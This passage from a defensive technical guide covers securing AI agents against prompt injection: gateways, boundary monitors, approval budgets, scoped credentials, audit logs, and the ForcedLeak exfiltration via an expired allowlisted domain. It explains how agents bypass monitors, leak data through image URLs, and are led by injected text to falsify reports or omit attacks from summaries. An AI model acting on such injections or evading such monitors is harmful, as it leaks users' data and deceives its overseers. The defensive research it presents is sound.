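Storing the approved call doesn't protect against later changes to the records it depends on. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore ties an approval to the state of those records as well as to the call's content, and lets it authorise only one execution. If Maria approves an invoice payment and Jonas then blocks the supplier in the accounting system, the approval is void even though the payment itself hasn't changed. Immediately before paying, the gateway has to check that the relevant records are still the same. The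 supplier could still be blocked in the short gap between the check and the payment, unless the accounting system can do both as one indivisible step.

### Actions that never reach the gateway

The discussion so far covers only calls that arrive at the gateway. Complete mediation means that no action can reach its target without being checked. A gateway for declared tools provides this only if the agent has no other way to act.

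Suppose the firm gives Maria's assistant a terminal to tidy up spreadsheets. When the assistant runs a script, the gateway receives one call to the terminal tool, with the script's name as an argument. The script can then connect to a mail server and send the bank details without calling the mail tool. With an ordinary browser, the assistant could log in to a webmail page and send the details from there, and the gateway would receive only clicks and keystrokes. A plug-in that opens its own network connection bypasses the gateway. Nothing applies the rule about recipients in any of these cases, even though the rule is correct.

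Hempel and colleagues point out that for monitors at the level of tool calls, complete mediation is an assumption about how the system is installed. The monitor's own code can't guarantee it. The easiest way to satisfy the assumption is to leave out the terminal and the browser, which an assistant that summarises email may not need. If the assistant needs them, the operating system or a virtual machine has to block every connection except the one to the gateway.

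The firm can test from inside the agent's environment whether the agent can bypass the gateway. A technician would try to reach the mail server, an outside website and the shared files directly, both from a script and from each plug-in. Every attempt should fail. The test covers only the routes the technician thinks of, and the firm has to repeat it whenever it adds a tool.

### Checking at the system boundary

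Kairos, the design by Hempel and colleagues, closes these routes by checking file operations and network requests at the edge of the agent's virtual machine, whatever produced them. This placement supports three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

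The guarantees follow from the design by a short argument and hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely. They depend on the trusted components listed earlier and on the agent having no way out except the connection to the model provider and the monitored channels for files, network traffic and the user's terminal. Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels and harm caused by the text of the agent's answer alone.

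The second guarantee lets the monitor postpone a decision. In the paper's example, a programming agent sets up a project by following an online guide. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs automatically before each saved change to the code. Legitimate guides include such steps too, so a monitor that has to decide immediately must either block normal work or risk allowing an attack. Kairos instead writes the hook to a temporary layer visible only to the agent, and the agent continues working. When the agent next saves a change, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle (the person or model that settles cases the policy leaves open) discards the hook based on this evidence. The hook never reached the real project. Tether also works on temporary copies, but it decides after each command, while Kairos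 can leave a decision open over several steps.

Only some network requests can wait in this way. If a request only delivers something, Kairos holds it and gives the agent a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the answer, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before it leaves. This applies to the variant of the attack on Maria in which the assistant fetches an address with the bank details appended, because sending that request gives the attacker the details.

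Kairos adds little delay, about two milliseconds for a file operation and one for a request. Consulting the oracle adds more overhead. It increased token use by 17.7% in runs without an attack and by 33.6% in runs with one, though CaMeL reportedly uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Held effects also make long tasks harder to complete. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, an agent protected by Kairos completed 37.1% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% for an unprotected agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded 90% as often as usual, and those that continued past two or more succeeded 62% as often.

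The larger difficulty is that the monitor at the boundary receives Maria's message as a request to a mail server with some content in it. A rule about recipients is easy to write for a tool call with a `to` field, but here the monitor would first have to find the recipient in the request. Cases the policy can't express go to the oracle.

| | Check at the tool call | Check at the system boundary |
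|---|---|---|
| What the monitor sees | The tool's name and its arguments | File operations and network requests |
| Message to Jonas through the mail tool | A recipient, a subject and a body | A request to the mail server |
| Message sent by a script | Only the command that started the script | The same kind of request as from the mail tool |
| What complete mediation depends on | The agent has no undeclared way to act | The isolation layer has no unmonitored way out |

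The published results provide little evidence about this difficulty. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. But AgentDojo's tools exist only as objects in a program's memory, with no real files or network connections, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy also specified which argument of each tool named the destination. The tests therefore measured how well the policy and the oracle work when they have information that a monitor at a real boundary would lack. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no existing benchmark builds attacks from actual effects on a system.

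They regard the two kinds of check as complementary. Maria's firm could check recipients at the tool gateway, where the rule is easy to write, and use the boundary only to block all network connections that don't come from the gateway. That wouldn't require an oracle or any analysis of requests, but the assistant's scripts would have no network access.

### How much the quality of the checks matters

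Even when every call goes through the gateway, the result depends on how carefully the monitor examines the arguments. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares four monitors on the same 13 tasks. The agent has five tools that read data and seven that change something, such as by sending an email or adjusting a machine's set point. A separate program judges each run independently of the defence under test. It puts the arguments of every executed call in standard form and compares them with what the user's request authorised.

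The researchers first ran the monitors' code, without any model, on 33 variants of harmful calls. Some had a recipient, web address or file path in an unusual form that a careless check would misread. The researchers then repeated the tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attack episodes for each monitor and model. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of these episodes in which the attacker achieved their goal.

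| Monitor | What it checks | Harmful variants admitted (of 33) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 66 | 86 |
| Tool list | Whether the tool is allowed | 27 | 42 | 67 |
| Simple argument checks | Arguments, as written | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Hardened argument checks | Arguments, including unusual forms | 6 | 9 | 22 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this exact action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 | 1.3 | 7.7 |

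A list of allowed tools is not enough, since most of the damage comes from allowed tools with the wrong arguments. The simple and hardened checks did about equally well with real models, although the simple checks admit three times as many variants of an attack. The models copied the attacker's call without trying other ways to write it. In a simulation where the attacker did try variants, with up to 25 attempts, attacks succeeded 84.6% of the time against the simple checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones. A firm that tests its gateway only with a fixed set of attacks would probably miss this difference.

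With the strongest monitor in place, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of the episodes. The monitor let through two of 156 attacks with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger. All 14 belonged to one task, in which the user asked for a status report on pressure readings and the injected text told the model to falsify it. The user had authorised the report, the tool and the file, so the monitor had no grounds to refuse the call. If the researchers divided the episodes equally among the tasks, the larger model wrote a false report every time. The larger model's higher rate of successful attacks therefore reflects how readily it complied with the injected text, and a better check of the arguments would not have changed that rate.

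The near-perfect result on the other 12 tasks is partly due to the test's design, because the strongest monitor's permissions are identical to the list of authorised actions that the judge uses. A real firm has to write its policy without such a list. In a simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues removed rules at random and assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model. They scored the worst action in each episode from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with all the rules in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 when that chance was 60%.

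That scale may also understate the remaining harm. The same simulated attacker got an attack past the complete monitor in 23.1% of episodes, always through permitted actions such as a false report or an allowed email with a phishing link. None counted as severe, but the score depends only on the tool, so a false report gets 3 points whether it misstates a lunch order or the pressure in a boiler.

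The strongest monitor did not measurably reduce usefulness in the real runs, with 78 harmless episodes for each model. The larger model completed 99% of them with or without the monitor. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with the monitor, because without one it made unauthorised calls in 40% of harmless episodes, even though nobody was attacking it.

The same experiment tested defences inside the model's prompt. With a warning added, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call 65% of the time, down from 67%, and the larger model 55%, down from 86%. Marking the untrusted text and adding a second model call as a detector lowered the rates to 12% and 0%. The researchers' simulation had predicted worse results, with a 100% failure rate after 25 attempts, because it assumed that repeated attempts wear such defences down. However, the real attacks were fixed texts that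 nobody had tuned to the detector.

These results come from two models that are tiny by current standards. The attack rates may also be too low, because the judge counted a report as falsified only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, and because 13% of the smaller model's attack episodes ended in output that the researchers couldn't classify.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

A monitor can request Maria's approval for actions that the policy doesn't settle. Unlike a fence, an approval lets the assistant use a tool after it has read untrusted content. How much her approval covers matters, and Dongol compares two possibilities.

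In both, the assistant works through Maria's mail. At each turn, the assistant reads an email, Maria approves a reply, and the assistant sends it. The assistant's memory also contains the bank details, which no reply needs. In Tool Approval, her approval permits the next use of the mail tool, whatever the message contains. An attacker emails an instruction to send him the bank details. If the model follows it after Maria approves a reply but before the assistant sends that reply, the monitor allows the message to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor then refuses the reply she wanted.

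In Call Approval, Maria approves the exact recipient and text, so an injected instruction can send only the reply she approved. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and that nothing else does, so an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages learns nothing extra. The proof covers any injected instruction to send mail, but assumes that the model does not follow such instructions forever.

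The guarantee doesn't cover timing. Suppose the model tries to send a secret that happens to match the approved reply. The monitor allows the injected copy, which leaves one step earlier than the planned reply would have. An attacker who can measure that step learns that the secret and the reply match. This hardly matters for a long account number, but if the secret is a yes or a no and Maria often replies with one of those words, the attacker could learn the secret.

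Approving an exact call protects Maria only if the screen shows her that call. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes tests in which an argument's name imitates a trusted label on the approval screen, such as "Target", while the call's real target is different. The gateway should therefore build the display itself from the parsed call and keep its own labels visibly separate from anything the model wrote. It should also show the whole message as plain text, because Maria could otherwise miss white text on a white background a second time. Even if the display is accurate, she might approve the call without reading it. Agenra's monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but the reviewer must judge whether to approve the call.

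### Repeated requests and approval budgets

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated what happens when an attacker keeps asking. No people took part. The reviewer in the simulation is a formula, and its numbers are assumptions that the researchers chose and did not measure. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful call is

$$h = 0.9 \cdot \max(0.3,\ 1 - 0.3L) \cdot 0.93^{k},$$

where $L$ is the average number of approval requests in a harmless task, which stands for tiredness, and $k$ is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With $L = 0.6$, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful calls at first and only 36% after ten earlier requests.

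With this reviewer and no monitor, an attacker in full control of the model achieved a severe action in every episode. Making the reviewer immune to tiredness and to repeated requests lowered this only to 92.6%. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a reviewer misses each harmful request with a constant probability $m$, the chance that at least one of $n$ requests gets through is

$$1 - (1-m)^n.$$

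For $m = 0.1$, this is 10% for one request, 65% for ten and 93% for 25. A careful reviewer only delays an attacker who can keep making requests.

An approval budget limits $n$. After a fixed number of requests in one episode, ordinary code refuses any more without showing them to anyone. The table gives the simulated results for human review without a monitor.

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action | Average worst harm (0–10) | Harmless tasks completed |
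|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 10.00 | 99.5% |

A bound exists for any reviewer who catches at least some share of the requests, but the exact percentages depend on the invented reviewer. The bound is too weak for human review to replace the monitor, since about one episode in six ended in a severe action even with a single request.

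The budget also has to cover the right period. If Maria's assistant gets a new budget with every email, an attacker can get more budget by sending more emails. A daily limit prevents this, but an attacker can use it up in the morning, and the gateway will then refuse Maria's own requests for the rest of the day.

In the simulation, asking the reviewer about severe actions made no difference with the strongest monitor, because it had already blocked every harmful one. Asking about minor actions once untrusted content had entered the session reduced the average worst harm from 0.69 to 0.26, and added 0.57 requests per harmless task. The gain comes from stopping false reports and misleading emails that no rule forbids, and it assumes that the reviewer can recognise them. Maria would probably notice a strange link in a message to Jonas, but to notice a false delivery date in the summary, she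 would have to read the supplier's email herself.

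## Least privilege and audit logs

Even a well-designed monitor will sometimes approve a harmful message, because a rule is too broad, a label is wrong or Maria confirms without reading. What the attacker can do then depends on the assistant's credentials and network connections. Afterwards, the firm needs a log to find out what happened and which part of the application failed.

### The confused deputy

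In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the customers' billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. He had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the bills.

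Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It used its own permission to save statistics and should have used the user's to save his output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which permission to check. The operating system let it write the user's output to the billing file because the compiler itself had permission to write there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which he could do only if he had access to that file himself.

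Maria's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The supplier can't read the firm's bank details, but the assistant can because it has Maria's access. When it follows the hidden paragraph, the mail server accepts the request because the password is correct. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

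### Narrower credentials

If the firm gives the assistant one account that can open everybody's mail, an injection in Maria's session can also reach Jonas's mailbox. A credential for Maria's mailbox alone prevents that. The firm can also issue a narrower credential for each task. To summarise the supplier's message, the assistant needs only a few minutes of read access to that conversation. With a credential limited to that access, the hidden paragraph could at worst make the assistant leak correspondence that the supplier already has, even if the monitor approved every call.

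Many services offer only broad permissions, such as reading a whole mailbox. The gateway can hold the broad permission and give the assistant a tool that opens a single conversation. The gateway's code then enforces the limit, so a mistake there can give the assistant access to the whole mailbox.

The gateway should hold the passwords and keys, and add them only when it runs an approved call. An injection can still misuse the mail tool during the session, but the attacker can't steal the password and use it later from another computer. In Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt, Claude Code could read the cloud credentials, so one successful prompt would have given an outsider lasting access.

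Data also needs access checks before it reaches the model. Suppose the firm's assistant searches all company documents through its own account, and its instructions tell the model to withhold anything the user isn't allowed to see. Jonas has no access to the payroll, but the search results contain it. A hidden paragraph in any document he asks about could make the model include salaries in its answer. If the database applies Jonas's access rights when it runs the search, the salaries never enter the model's context. The database must use his current rights, because a search index with last month's permissions may return files that the firm has since closed to him.

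This filter wouldn't protect the bank details from an attack on Maria, who is entitled to read them. For her, only a limit based on the task helps, and somebody has to decide what each task needs, which is as hard as writing the policy. A credential that is too narrow also stops useful work, just as a missing rule does.

### An agent without standing credentials

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage cloud servers. The agent has no credentials that would let it change anything. It sends each proposed change to an admission service, which signs a certificate if the change follows the organisation's rules. A separate program, the broker, then makes the change.

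In their example, an agent wants to open port 443 of a firewall to a range of internal addresses. The certificate contains the operation, the firewall, the port and the address range, along with a time limit, the policy version and a number that the broker accepts only once. Before it acts, the broker confirms that:

- the signature is genuine and the request matches the certificate;
- the certificate is current, and nobody has revoked it or used it before;
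- the policy hasn't changed, and the firewall's state is close enough to what the admission service saw;
- the cloud platform, or a proxy in front of it, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

The broker then obtains a temporary credential for this one operation. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 900 seconds on AWS, the shortest period AWS allows. The platform can restrict the credential to one firewall but may not be able to restrict it to one port. If it can't, the broker's proxy checks the port and addresses against the certificate before forwarding the request.

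He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent can't change the infrastructure without a valid certificate for that change. The proof assumes that the cloud platform accepts changes only from the broker, the temporary sessions the broker creates, and emergency accounts that agents can't reach. An old administrator key left in the agent's environment would therefore defeat the design. The proof also relies on the admission service's signing key, the revocation service, the broker's database and the platform's access controls.

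The prototype's guarantee is slightly weaker than the theorem's. The prototype compares each certificate with a local copy of the revocation counter, which can be five seconds old, and the longest delay He and Yu measured before revocation took full effect was 5.2 seconds. Revocation stops the broker from issuing new credentials but doesn't cancel those it has already issued. On AWS, anyone who stole such a credential might be able to use it for up to 15 minutes, within its limits.

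In He and Yu's tests, the broker rejected all 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, including reused certificates and altered parameters. These cases show that the code follows its specification, but nobody searched for faults that the specification had missed. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS, which hardly matters for changes that happen a few times a day. However, a broker outage stops every agent's work.

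The broker doesn't check whether a certified change is wise, so if an attacker gets the admission service to approve a harmful firewall rule, the broker will install it. But the credential for that rule can't be used to delete a database, whereas an agent with an ordinary administrator's account could install the rule and delete the database.

### An allowed destination that had expired

Restricting outgoing connections can stop a theft even after the model has read the bank details and the monitor has approved a bad call. If the assistant's computer can connect only to the firm's mail server and the model provider, a request to the attacker's web server fails. The restriction depends on the list of permitted destinations, and one such list failed in 2025.

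The security company Noma found the flaw, which it called ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10. According to Noma's disclosure, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum, the researchers filled in a web form for prospective customers and hid instructions among ordinary questions in its description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent to look at this entry and answer the questions, the agent also looked up other prospects' email addresses and ended its reply with an image whose web address contained them. Loading the image sent the addresses to the researchers' server.

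Salesforce had a Content Security Policy against this, which listed the sites from which the browser could load images. One listed domain had belonged to Salesforce's own services, and Willison (2025) noted that it stayed on the list after its registration expired. The researchers bought the domain for five dollars.

The model followed the attacker's instructions, which designers of such a system have to expect. The list of permitted destinations should have contained the damage, but it failed because nobody maintained it. The browser enforced the list correctly. However, a domain on the list had expired, so its unchanged entry now allowed data to be sent to whoever owned that domain. The list also allowed every address under amazonaws.com, where anybody can rent storage, so an attacker may not have needed the expired domain.

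The agent's access was also too broad. The employee had asked about one prospect, but the agent could look up all of them. If its credential had covered only that prospect's entry, the leak would have contained little except what the attacker had typed into the form.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and regained control of the domain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from 8 September Salesforce enforced a separate list of trusted web addresses for its agents, and that customers' administrators must add every outside domain their agents need. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce said its patches prevent agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. It presented the list as an additional layer that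 stops data from leaving after an injection has succeeded.

The new list can fail in the same way if an administrator leaves an abandoned domain on it. A firm that keeps such a list should enter exact host names, remove those it no longer needs and check regularly who owns the rest.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* also describe changes from August 2025 that make agents ask for confirmation before actions such as resetting a password or cancelling an order. Those confirmations would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which used none of these actions. It sent the data out through an image in the agent's answer, a route that a gateway for tool calls doesn't cover. The restriction on outgoing connections for Maria's assistant must therefore also apply to the window where she reads the summary.

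### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in a session: (A) processing untrustworthy inputs, (B) having access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) changing state or communicating externally. This rule of thumb is also a quick way to decide which privilege to remove.

Meta discusses an email agent that, like Maria's, has all three, and gives three ways to fix it. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run without access to real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. To get a summary of the supplier's email, Maria's firm would choose to restrict C, because she needs the agent to read both outside mail and her own.

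Properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet, then permanently turns off communication when it starts working with internal systems. In Dongol's terms this is a middle fence, so it is safe only if the agent has nothing private in its context or memory while it is online.

Meta claims that an injection will have no meaningful impact on an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state or communicate externally, but has no access to sensitive data or systems. The accompanying diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels the overlap of any two of these three properties "Safe". Ariel Fogel contradicts that label, warning that researchers have demonstrated attacks with only two of the properties.

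Suppose the firm runs a separate assistant that answers questions from its website and can't open any files or mailboxes. An injected instruction makes it write to customers from the firm's address, saying that the account number for payments has changed. The customers then pay the attacker, even though no secret has leaked.

Meta could reply that permission to send mail in the firm's name counts as access to a sensitive system, so this assistant has all three properties. The rule then gives the correct answer, but nearly any tool worth misusing also counts as sensitive, and few agents have only A and C. If B covers only confidential data, agents with only A and C are common and not safe. Anyone applying the rule has to decide what B covers before counting an agent's properties.

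The other pairs have weaknesses too. An agent with A and B can mislead its user, and it may have a way to communicate that nobody has noticed. Someone who counted only the tools that send messages could have classified the ForcedLeak agent as having A and B only. An agent with B and C depends on its trusted senders, whose accounts an attacker can take over. Meta says that the rule does not cover spam, excessive privileges or misinformation in an agent's answers, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

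### What an entry needs to contain

Suppose the firm discovers that a stranger received its bank details in a blind copy of a summary that the assistant sent to Jonas. An ordinary mail log records the time and the recipients, but not why the monitor allowed the message.

| Field | Entry for this message | What the firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with sources and labels | Maria's request from her logged-in window (2), supplier's email from the mailbox (1) | Whether the host labelled each source correctly |
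| Policy version | Version 14 | Which rules applied at that moment |
| Exact arguments | Jonas in `to`, the stranger in `bcc`, full text of the body | What the monitor approved |
| Verdict and reason | Allowed by the rule for messages to Jonas | Which rule let the message through |
| Approval | None required | Whether somebody confirmed this exact message |
| Result | Accepted by the mail server at 10:42 | Whether the action took place |

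Here the labels are correct, and the fault is in version 14 of the policy, which has no rule for hidden copies. Other values in the same fields would point to faults in other components. If the email had label 2, the labelling step would be at fault. The gateway would be at fault if the message went out after a refusal or differed from the approved arguments.

The gateway should record the verdict before it runs the call and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the firm can see from the missing result that the message may have gone out. He and Yu's broker reserves the certificate's one-time number in its database before it contacts the cloud platform. In 25 simulated crashes during or just after the call, the recovery program used that number to check on the platform whether the change had happened, and it completed every record correctly. Where a platform doesn't support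 this check, the broker treats the certificate as used.

### Replaying a decision

If ordinary code makes the decision, an investigator can run it again on the recorded inputs and compare the verdicts. PACE's separate verifier does this for data flows. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, built a design for financial agents around the idea. The agent can only propose a payment or other transaction in a fixed format. An independent program then computes

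$$C(I, G, A, P_v, Q, S_t, H) \in \{(\tau, r),\ (\bot, r)\}.$$

Here $I$ is the proposal, $G$ identifies the agent and the people responsible for it, $A$ is the agent's mandate, $P_v$ is the policy in version $v$, $Q$ describes the quality of the inputs, $S_t$ is the state of the accounts and other systems at time $t$, and $H$ is any human approval. The result is a single-use permission $\tau$ or a refusal $\bot$, each with a reason code $r$. The same seven inputs always give the same result, so the log must preserve all seven.

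For each decision, the log needs either a copy of the data the monitor used, such as the policy, contact list or account balance, or a reference to a version that nobody can change. Suppose version 14 of a firm's policy allows payments of up to €5,000 and the agent pays €4,000. A week later the firm lowers the limit to €3,000. An investigator who replays the payment under the current policy instead of version 14 gets a refusal and may wrongly suspect the monitor.

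Replay can't reliably reproduce a language model's verdict. If the monitor consults a classifier, the log should store the classifier's output as another input, and the replay then checks only what the monitor did with it. Gong and colleagues also keep the agent's explanation of its proposal separate from the reason code. The explanation may help someone understand a mistake, but it had no part in the decision, and an attacker may have influenced it.

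The researchers tested the design on 48 scripted cases from four areas of finance, without a live model. It refused all 36 unauthorised transactions and accepted all eight legitimate ones. A version that ran its checks inside the agent's own control program refused 16 of the 36, and an agent without checks refused none. The full design recorded all 13 required items of evidence and replayed all 48 decisions. The other two versions recorded about half the items or fewer and couldn't replay any decisions. The researchers wrote the cases, the comparison versions and the list of evidence themselves, so the perfect scores show only that the program works as designed.

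In the remaining four cases, the payment went through but the service never arrived. The two simpler versions marked these transactions as complete. The full design left them open, with a named person responsible for resolving them. Similarly, a log entry that records the mail server accepting Maria's message doesn't prove that Jonas received it.

Gong and colleagues also looked at what a record of completed actions shows alone. Their sample was 1,193 likely payments made through a protocol for automated purchases and recorded on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Anyone can read the payer, recipient, amount and outcome of each payment, but the blockchain doesn't show who gave an agent its mandate, which policy allowed the payment or whether the buyer received anything.

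### A chain of three entries

An attacker who reaches the log may want to change it. A hash chain makes some changes visible. Each entry gets a hash, or digest, that depends on the entry itself and on the digest before it:

$$h_i = \mathrm{hash}(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

A toy function shows how this works. Let each entry be a number, start with $h_0 = 0$, and let $h_i$ be the remainder when $10h_{i-1} + e_i$ is divided by 97. The log has three entries: the assistant read the supplier's email ($e_1 = 12$), it sent the bank details to an outside address ($e_2 = 45$), and it sent the summary to Jonas ($e_3 = 30$). Then

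$$h_1 = 12, \qquad h_2 = 165 - 97 = 68, \qquad h_3 = 710 - 7 \cdot 97 = 31.$$

The attacker changes the middle entry to show that the bank details went to Jonas, which has the code 46. An auditor who recomputes the chain now gets 69 where the log has 68. If the attacker also changes that digest to 69, the last digest should be 41, but the log still has 31.

The attacker can avoid this by recomputing every later digest or by deleting the last two entries. Either change leaves the log internally consistent, so the firm can notice it only if it has kept the final digest, 31, where the attacker can't alter it.

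| Change | Digests in the log | Recomputed digests | Visible from the log alone | Visible with 31 kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 68, 31 | 12, 68, 31 | – | – |
| Entry 2 edited | 12, 68, 31 | 12, 69, 41 | Yes | Yes |
| Entries 2 and 3 removed | 12 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Entry 2 edited and the chain rewritten | 12, 69, 41 | 12, 69, 41 | No | Yes |

A real log uses a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same digest. This is easy with the toy function, since replacing 45 with 142 leaves the digest unchanged.

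The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the firm made it. If the gateway sends the latest digest to a separate service every midnight, an attacker who breaks in at noon can rewrite that morning's entries. Sending the digest after every entry closes most of this gap. The service should accept new digests but not allow changes to old ones, and neither the agent nor the monitor's administrator should control it. Gong and colleagues suggest a blockchain for organisations that don't trust each other's records, but they see less use for one where a single institution controls all the systems. Maria's firm could use an account with another provider.

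The broker in He and Yu's design signs each record, so nobody without the broker's key can edit a record unnoticed. But the signatures don't link the records, so deleting one leaves the others valid. He and Yu simply assume that nobody can delete records from the database.

### What the log can't show

By the time the firm reads the log entry about the hidden copy, the stranger has the bank details and the firm can't recall the message. An alert may let the firm cancel the assistant's credentials before the next message, which helps more if those credentials cover one task and expire soon.

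The log also omits actions that bypassed the gateway, which are failures of complete mediation. If a plug-in sends mail with its own password, the log has no entry for that message, though every entry in the chain is still correct. The firm can look for such gaps by comparing the gateway's entries with the mail server's own records. If the server delivered 42 messages from the assistant's account yesterday and the gateway recorded 41, either one message bypassed the gateway or somebody removed its entry. Gong and colleagues require the same kind of comparison before an auditor treats a log as complete.

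The log also can't prove that a label was right. If the host wrongly gave the supplier's email label 2, the entry records that label, the chain protects it from later changes, and a replay confirms that the monitor was correct to allow the message given that label. To find the mistake, an investigator needs the evidence behind the label, such as the channel the text came through and the original email with its headers. A replay can't show that the policy was sensible, either. An attacker who controls the monitor can also write false entries from the start, and the chain will preserve them.

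### Private data in the log

An entry detailed enough for a replay contains Maria's request, the supplier's email and the bank details in the message. The log therefore becomes a second copy of the firm's most sensitive data, and it may outlast the originals. The agent should have no access to it, and few people should be able to read it.

Logged text can also carry an attack. If Maria asks the assistant to explain yesterday's entries, the model reads the hidden paragraph again. The host should keep the original label on logged text, so the supplier's words stay at label 1.

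Gong and colleagues keep personal and commercially sensitive data in a separate store and publish only its digests. This also lets the firm delete an email without breaking the chain, which contains only the email's digest. If the chain contained the email's text, removing it would break every later digest.

A plain digest doesn't hide a value that somebody can guess. Anyone who suspects that an entry contains a certain account number can hash that number and compare the digests, and a computer can try every number in a short format. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the firm stores the random value with the private data and deletes both together.

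The firm has to decide how long to keep the private part. Once it deletes the supplier's email and the message, it can still show that the monitor recorded a decision and that nobody has changed the record since, but it can't replay the decision or check whether the email had the right label. If an attack is discovered only months later, as can happen with text stored in an assistant's memory, the firm may have already deleted the evidence.

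## Harms that a correct monitor still permits

Suppose every part of Maria's application works. The host labels the supplier's email correctly, the policy is what the firm wants, and every call goes through the gateway. This time the hidden paragraph contains an instruction to write that the goods will arrive on Friday, rather than a request for the bank details. The visible text says the goods are three weeks late. Maria reads the summary and promises her customers delivery on Monday. The monitor has worked correctly, because the model never proposed an action that it should have blocked.

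### False, slanted and incomplete summaries

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, one of which distinguishes attacks that change which tools an agent uses from attacks that change only the contents of its calls and answers. The false delivery date is an attack of the second kind, so a defence that blocks unwanted tool calls does not stop it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms from their goals.

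An attacker may not need an instruction. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that search many sources and write reports, describes attacks that use a 13-word text, persuasive rewriting or only true evidence. None of these contains a command, so defences that separate instructions from data find no instruction to isolate. The supplier could likewise mislead Maria's assistant by writing a false date in the visible part of his email.

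False statements can do lasting damage if the agent stores them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added plainly worded falsehoods, with no instruction or trigger, to an agent's memory. An undefended memory lost 65% of its value, only partly because the agent repeated the false answers. Control-flow protections such as CaMeL's don't address this, because the agent follows its plan correctly but uses false information.

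A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that summarise security logs containing text from an attacker. With simple defences, the most effective injection method made the model omit the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act in 96% of cases. Restricting the form of the output lowered this to 38%. With the simple defences, the summaries almost never called the activity harmless outright, so a filter for that verdict would have missed nearly every successful injection. When Maria's firm investigates an incident, it should therefore read the log entries as well as any summary the assistant writes.

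### Attributing a claim and checking it

Labels can help a summary attribute claims to their sources. "The supplier says the goods will arrive on Friday" is better than "The goods will arrive on Friday", because Maria knows whose word she is relying on. But a correct attribution establishes only that the supplier made the claim, and the goods may still be late.

Shkolnikov measured attribution separately from resistance to injected commands. In 25 cases where only a web page contained a relevant fact, the protected model credited the page 92% of the time. The unprotected model never did, but it received all its inputs in one block without source labels. When a web page contradicted a retrieved document, the protected model followed the document in all 40 cases, compared with 52% for the unprotected model. Following the document gives the right answer only if the document is correct, and the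 model can do this only when a more trusted source covers the same point as the web page.

The results for planted false facts were much less clear. The protected model kept them out of 82% of its answers, compared with 67% for the unprotected model, but there were too few cases to establish a difference. The protected model is instructed to omit checkable claims that don't serve the request and never to judge whether a claim is true. A false delivery date still serves Maria's request, so the model would keep it.

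Other components can reduce this harm. The interface can show the visible email beside the summary, which would expose a date that appears only in hidden text. For an invoice, ordinary code can compare the amount with the order in the accounting system. Neither check helps if the supplier lies in the visible text about something the firm has no record of, in which case Maria would have to call the carrier.

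### Permitted actions with bad contents

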